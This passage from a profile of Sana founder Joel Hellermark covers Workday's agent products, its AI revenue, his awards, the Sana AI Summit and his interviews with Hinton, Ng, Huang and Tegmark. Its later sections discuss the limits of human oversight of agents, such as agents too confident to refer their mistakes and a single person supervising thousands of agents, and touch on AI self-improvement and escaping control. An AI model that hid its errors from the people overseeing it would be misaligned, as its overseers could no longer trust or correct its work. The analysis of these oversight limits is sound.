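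These checks are good at stopping unauthorised actions but much weaker at stopping permitted actions that are mistaken. If the manager has two employees called Maria and the agent picks the wrong one, the raise breaks no rule, and only a person who reads the confirmation carefully will catch the mistake. Kazmaier told ITPro that Workday was "engineering the hallucinations away" through clean data and safeguards, which is too strong a claim for a system that relies on the user to catch this error.

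The October products also rely less on the user, with "autopilot" agents that start work when data changes, without anyone asking. In the recruiting example that Dotson describes, a person still decides which candidates go forward, but the agent then schedules the interviews by itself. Letting an agent act alone on salaries would be riskier, since a badly timed interview is easy to fix.

### Bersin's praise and his doubt

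Bersin, the analyst who has written most about Hellermark's work at Workday, has used Sana daily for almost three years. He calls it elegant, fast and enjoyable, and doubts that most users feel that way about Workday's older screens. He considers Sana Learn one of the most advanced products of its kind and thinks Workday has not yet grasped how much it could do with it. He agrees with Hellermark's complaint that "everyone is ignoring the big boring problem of bad context", meaning that an agent is limited by the quality of the company information it gets.

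Bersin's business ties to Sana have also grown closer. In November 2026 Workday (2026) announced that it would offer his firm's assistant, Galileo, to Workday customers inside Sana. On the May call, Bhusri told investors that industry analysts, "typically a skeptical group", were impressed, and that one had called the changes the "Re-Invention of Workday". That phrase nearly matches the title of Bersin's article, so the analyst was probably Bersin, a business partner.

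Bersin doubts that all customers will keep their agents inside Workday, as the company recommends. Workday argues that an agent built outside its system would not know the customer's rules and might break them. Bersin accepts that rebuilding those rules elsewhere would be expensive, and he expects some companies to stay inside Workday because that is easier. But he expects others to use tools from Microsoft, Google or ServiceNow for agents that work across several departments, and to let those agents consult Workday only when they need to. He thinks this is fine for Workday as long as it doesn't charge too much for access.

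Workday seems to have accepted much of this. It lets customers build their own agents with its connectors, or call its agents from Microsoft Teams, Copilot and Gemini, and it is starting to charge for each use by outside programs. This protects Workday's income if employees prefer another assistant. It helps less with Hellermark's original aim of owning the interface, because an employee who approves an invoice in Claude doesn't have to open Sana.

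### Workday's AI sales and Sana's share

Workday reports its AI sales for the company as a whole. In May it was approaching $500 million in annual recurring revenue from AI agents, about 5 percent of the subscription revenue it expected for the year. For the quarter to 31 October 2026, Bhusri reported nearly $150 million in new annual contract value from AI products, more than three times the figure a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat*). More than 2,200 core customers had bought at least one AI product.

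These totals include products unrelated to Sana, such as Paradox's recruiting tools, and Workday does not publish Sana's share. Some of the year-on-year growth also came from acquisitions, since the earlier quarter ended four days before the Sana purchase closed and included none of Sana's sales. On the other hand, customers get Sana for Workday within their existing contracts, so even if millions of people used it every day, little of that use would appear as AI revenue.

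Workday's goodwill is another indirect check on how Sana has performed. Goodwill is the amount a company pays for an acquisition beyond the value of the acquired business's identifiable assets, and the company must write it down if the business loses enough value. In its August accounts, Workday (2026) reported $5.23 billion of goodwill at the end of July, almost the same as in January, so it had made no large write-down. But this total covers all of Workday's acquisitions, so Sana could easily have disappointed without changing it much.

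AI sales have not yet sped up Workday's overall growth. Subscription revenue rose 14 percent in the quarter to April and 12.8 percent in the quarter to October, and Workday forecast 10 percent for the next quarter. Its shares fell more than 7 percent the day it reported the October quarter's results in November. New contracts take time to turn into revenue, so the AI sales may lift growth later.

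In September, Workday also announced that it would cut about 2.5 percent of its workforce, roughly 500 people, mostly in product and technology, where Hellermark works. Six months earlier, he had told ITPro that Sana was hiring as many software engineers as it could. Hellermark was still Chief AI Officer in October, according to Dotson and Nusca, and Riley mentions no change to his post in November.

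## Public recognition and what Hellermark says about AI

Hellermark won his first national award at about 21, before Sana had launched its product for businesses. According to a speaker biography from Headspring, an executive education company, the Swedish business weekly *Veckans Affärer* recognised him as Sweden's "top talent" in 2018. Nordic Business Forum calls the magazine's award "Entrepreneur of the Year" and links it to his founding Sana at 19. Both probably refer to the same prize. "Top talent" fits better, since Sana was promising in 2018 but did not yet have much business.

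His other distinctions come mostly from Headspring and from the biography that Slush published.

| Year | Distinction | Awarding body | What it recognised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Top talent, or Entrepreneur of the Year | *Veckans Affärer* | Starting Sana at 19 | Headspring; Nordic Business Forum |
| About 2018 | 25 and Under in Northern Europe | Nordic Business Forum | Young founders and other achievers | Nordic Business Forum |
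| 2019 | Top ten under-35s | *The Guardian* | Changing the world for the better | Headspring |
| 2021 | 30 Under 30 | *Forbes* | Achievement before the age of 30 | Slush |
| After 2021 | AI 50 (for Sana) | *Forbes* | Promising business uses of AI | Slush |
| Unknown | AI specialist | Swedish government | An appointment, not a prize | Headspring |

The Nordic Business Forum entry comes from the organisation that made the list. The *Guardian*, *Forbes* and government items come from speaker biographies, which describe him generously. Headspring places Hellermark among TED's "illustrious influencers" for a talk on AI and education, apparently his 2017 TEDx talk in Stockholm. Local organisers run TEDx events under licence from TED. Slush writes that he "topped" the 30 Under 30, but *Forbes* doesn't rank those lists, so this probably means the magazine featured him prominently.

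Headspring gives no date, ministry or task for the government appointment, so it could be anything from a seat on a committee to a single consultation. With more detail, it would be the most interesting item, because it would show that officials wanted his advice. Sana's first place in Duolingo's 2018 contest is stronger evidence of technical ability than any of these honours, because Duolingo scored every entry on the same data and did not consider the founder's age.

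### The Sana AI Summit

Hellermark also started his own conference, the Sana AI Summit, in Stockholm in 2023. Its first speakers included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the online course company Coursera.

The second summit took place on 15 May 2024, according to Sana (2024). Billing saw a couple of hundred people gather at an old church on Skeppsholmen, an island in central Stockholm. Hellermark welcomed them to "the capital of AI", then admitted that nobody calls Stockholm that. He used the event to launch the A-4 version of Sana's assistant. Executives from Spotify, the phone maker Nothing and The Browser Company also discussed what the user interface for AGI should look like, a question Sana faced too.

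The 2025 summit, again in Stockholm, featured the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the physicist David Deutsch. The summit moved to the New York Public Library on 21 May 2026. According to Sana (2026), the speakers included the economist Tyler Cowen, the novelist Benjamín Labatut and the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker, who argued that technology is a form of life. Bersin, in *Reflections On The Sana AI Summit In New York City*, also lists Anton Osika, Sana's first employee. Each guest took home a book from a selection that included *Frankenstein*.

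Cowen said that the smarter AI becomes, the harder it is for people and organisations to learn to work with it. If he is right, large employers will not buy better models simply because they are better. That would help Sana sell training but slow its sales of agents.

The summit is partly marketing, since customers hear famous scientists and then watch a product demonstration. Sana credits its vice president Lauren Crichton with curating the entire 2026 programme, so the choice of speakers is a poor guide to Hellermark's views, and the interviews he conducts are a better one.

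### What he asked Hinton, Ng and Huang

Hellermark hosts Sana's podcast, Strange Loop, a series of filmed conversations with researchers and executives. He interviewed Ng and Huang in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark in 2024.

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks. According to Sana, Hellermark met him in London that April, six months before the prize, and the summit in May showed an edited version of their conversation. Hinton came in person in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the New York audience he had put the odds of a psychologist "hiding in computer science" winning the physics prize at one in two million.

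In the London interview, published as Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hellermark asked how language models learn to predict the next word, and why that is the wrong way to think about them. Hinton didn't accept that it was wrong. He argued that when someone asks a question, the next word is the first word of the answer, so a model has to understand the question to predict that word. His example was asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. The model replied that a hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton believes it had understood both as chain reactions. One shared idea takes less room in the network than two separate sets of facts, so training pushes models to find such analogies.

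Hellermark then asked what would take models beyond existing human knowledge. He suggested reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and learns from the results. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, first imitated human games and then became much stronger by playing itself.

Hinton agreed that this could be a missing piece but doubted that it was essential. He described training a network to read handwritten digits when half the labels were wrong, and its error rate still fell to 5 percent or less. This can happen when the wrong labels are scattered. If half the pictures of a 3 are labeled "3" and the rest are spread over the nine other digits, "3" is by far the most common label for that shape. A model can therefore do better than the people who taught it, provided they don't all make the same mistake. Hellermark's suggestion was also a good one, because later that year AI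 companies began releasing language models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

He also asked whether an assistant that had talked with someone all their life would feel anything on learning that the person was dying. Hinton thought AI systems can have feelings, because he defines a feeling as an action we would take if nothing held us back.

Hellermark asked Hinton how he chooses research problems. Hinton looks for something that everyone agrees on but that feels slightly wrong, then tries to show why with a small program. Hellermark's follow-up, "What sounds suspicious to you now?", was probably his best question. Hinton answered that artificial networks change at only two speeds. Their activity changes with every input and their connections change slowly during training, whereas connections in the brain change at many speeds.

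Hellermark asked both Ng and Huang how a company that builds on other people's models can defend its business, a problem Sana itself faced. In Sana's *Andrew Ng*, Ng warned that products which add only a thin layer to a model don't last, and compared them to the $1.99 app that once turned his iPhone into a flashlight. Huang was more reassuring in Sana's *Jensen Huang*, saying he saw no evidence that a deep understanding of customers had ever lost its value. Hellermark also told Ng that he had grown up taking Ng's courses, which may well include some of the Stanford classes Hellermark found at 13.

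Guests on Sana's *Strange Loop Podcast* have expressed opposing views about AI. In a 2025 episode, Deutsch discussed why current AI systems differ fundamentally from genuine intelligence, a position that is hard to reconcile with Hinton's claim that they understand in much the same way people do.

### The interface, AGI and "work itself"

Hellermark's most consistent view is that AI should extend what people can do. He told both Ng and Tegmark a story in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, describes everything he will make computers do, and Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, asks what he will do for humans. Hellermark also likes the word "polymath". In 2023 he spoke to Ng of a "polymath in your pocket" that has the world's knowledge and your company's. In New York in 2026 he declared "the era of the polymath", probably referring to the people using the agents.

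In May 2024 he told Billing that Sana was working towards "the interface for AGI". His plan for Sana depended on something close to the idea that whoever owns the interface will matter most, though he didn't quite say so. The argument is that customers can switch models fairly easily, while employees get used to the place where they type their requests. But employees can get just as used to a front end from OpenAI or Google.

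The term "AGI" overstated what the assistant did, which was look up company information and summarise it. Superintelligence usually means AI that goes beyond even AGI and far exceeds human ability in nearly everything. Hellermark had this in mind when he asked Huang what role people would have once AI was "orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans". Huang used the term in a much weaker sense, replying that he was already surrounded by "super intelligence" because his colleagues are far better than he is at certain skills.

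Only Huang's weaker sense could apply to Sana's products. An assistant that has indexed every contract in a company will be better than any employee at finding a particular clause, but not necessarily at deciding whether to sign.

By May 2026 Hellermark described the business differently. "We're not really selling software anymore. We're selling work itself," he said at the summit, according to Scott's article *Transcending the Software Status Quo* on Workday's site. He was now looking at the market for labour, which is much larger than the market for software. Suppose an employer pays $100 a year for one employee's software and $50,000 for her salary. An agent that takes over 1 percent of her work saves up to $500, five times the price of the software. The seller won't keep all of that, because competition will push the price down towards the cost of running the agent, and someone still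 has to check the results.

This is hard to reconcile with what he told Huang in 2023, that Sana wanted to augment people rather than replace them. An employer who buys AI to do 1 percent of a person's work will probably give that person something else to do, but one who buys it to do half may well hire fewer people. Bhusri expects AI to displace "a lot" of jobs within five years, according to Fortune's *Workday CEO Aneel Bhusri* (2026). Scott's account of the New York talk includes no such forecast from Hellermark.

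### The comparison with self-driving cars

Hellermark said in New York that agents are "a bit analogous to self-driving cars". He argued that the technology for the cars existed long before people could sit in the back seat, because developers first had to make sure the cars could be trusted. During that period, he said, "you need a lot of humans in the loop".

Hellermark is right that people supervise a new system closely at first, then less as it builds up a record. Office work has one advantage over driving, which is that an employer can correct a mistake like a wrong expense report, while a crash can't be undone.

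But an office agent's record takes longer to build. As a rule of thumb, to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, you need about 30,000 consecutive attempts without a failure. A large employer might process that many expense reports in a year, but if it has 5,000 employees and reviews each salary once a year, it needs six years to reach 30,000 salary reviews. Workday could pool results from many customers, but each has its own pay rules, so success at one company is weaker evidence about another.

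Mistakes are also harder to notice. A safety driver can see a car drifting towards the kerb and grab the wheel, but a salary that is 2 percent too low looks like any other.

Hellermark also describes much less supervision than a safety driver provides. A safety driver watches one car, but in New York Hellermark spoke of a single screen where he could oversee "thousands of agents" that refer questions to him when necessary. If 1,000 agents each finish one task an hour and refer 1 percent of those tasks to him, he gets ten questions an hour, which one person can handle. He doesn't see the other 990 tasks, including any that an agent got wrong but was too confident to refer.

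Huang had given Hellermark a more demanding version of the comparison three years earlier. He said Nvidia probably devotes as many resources to making self-driving cars safe as to making them drive, and he thought language models would need the same. By that standard, Workday should devote about as many resources to checking its agents as to building them. It at least warns customers against giving agents unchecked authority, according to Hindustan Times' *Everything AI does must have the right guardrails* (2026).

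### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Hellermark's questions about risk tend to favour moving quickly. After a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, he said to Ng, "I take it you're not scared," and asked for the key arguments against the pause, but not for those in favour.

Ng called the pause impractical and its premise misguided. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that people would see superhuman systems coming and learn to steer them, much as democracies steer large companies. He was more worried about bias, misinformation and the concentration of wealth and power. Hellermark correctly answered that none of those issues was new, but a new tool can make an old problem much worse by making it easier to cause.

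A year later Hinton raised the danger of people using AI for killer robots, mass surveillance and the manipulation of public opinion. Hellermark then asked him whether slowing the field down could also slow the benefits. Hinton said "Absolutely," but he expected no slowdown anyway because the United States and China are racing each other. He had not signed the letter, but thought maybe he should have, to make a political point. Hellermark didn't ask him about AI escaping human control.

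He went further with Tegmark, who takes that danger seriously. In Sana's *Max Tegmark*, he asked how AI could start improving itself when each model took six months and enormous computing power to train. Tegmark replied that the process had already begun, because programmers were using AI to write code, and that it would need fewer and fewer people. Hellermark then asked why Tegmark had "such a strong bias towards humans" over AI models. Tegmark answered, "Because I am a human," and talked about his one-year-old son.

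Tegmark wants AI companies to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drug companies must run clinical trials. He believes people would lose little, since 99 percent of what excites them about AI does not require smarter-than-human systems that nobody can control. Hellermark asked for a historical parallel, without challenging or endorsing the argument. Tegmark chose the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in 1942, three years before Hiroshima.

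Hellermark's own remarks on regulation are brief. He told Ng that governments can regulate companies but would find it "much tougher" with the open-source community, and asked whether that was the biggest risk. He also discussed regulation in *The AI assistant trained on your company's data*, an episode of The Stack Overflow Podcast, along with why AI assistants, in the words of the episode summary, "aren't turning into Terminators anytime soon". That is reasonable for an assistant that enrols employees in courses, but Hinton and Tegmark are worried about much more capable systems, and experience with office assistants doesn't settle whether those would be safe.

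He also has a financial interest in the subject. Sana earned money when employers trusted AI with more of their work, and Workday now does too. When he talked to Billing about AGI, he was hoping to raise more funding later that year.

In these interviews and talks, Hellermark doesn't set out a developed position on catastrophic risk. He doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is or say which systems companies should not build. His questions suggest that he is an optimist, but an interviewer may ask a question because the audience wants the answer. He also let Hinton and Tegmark present their views to Sana's customers.
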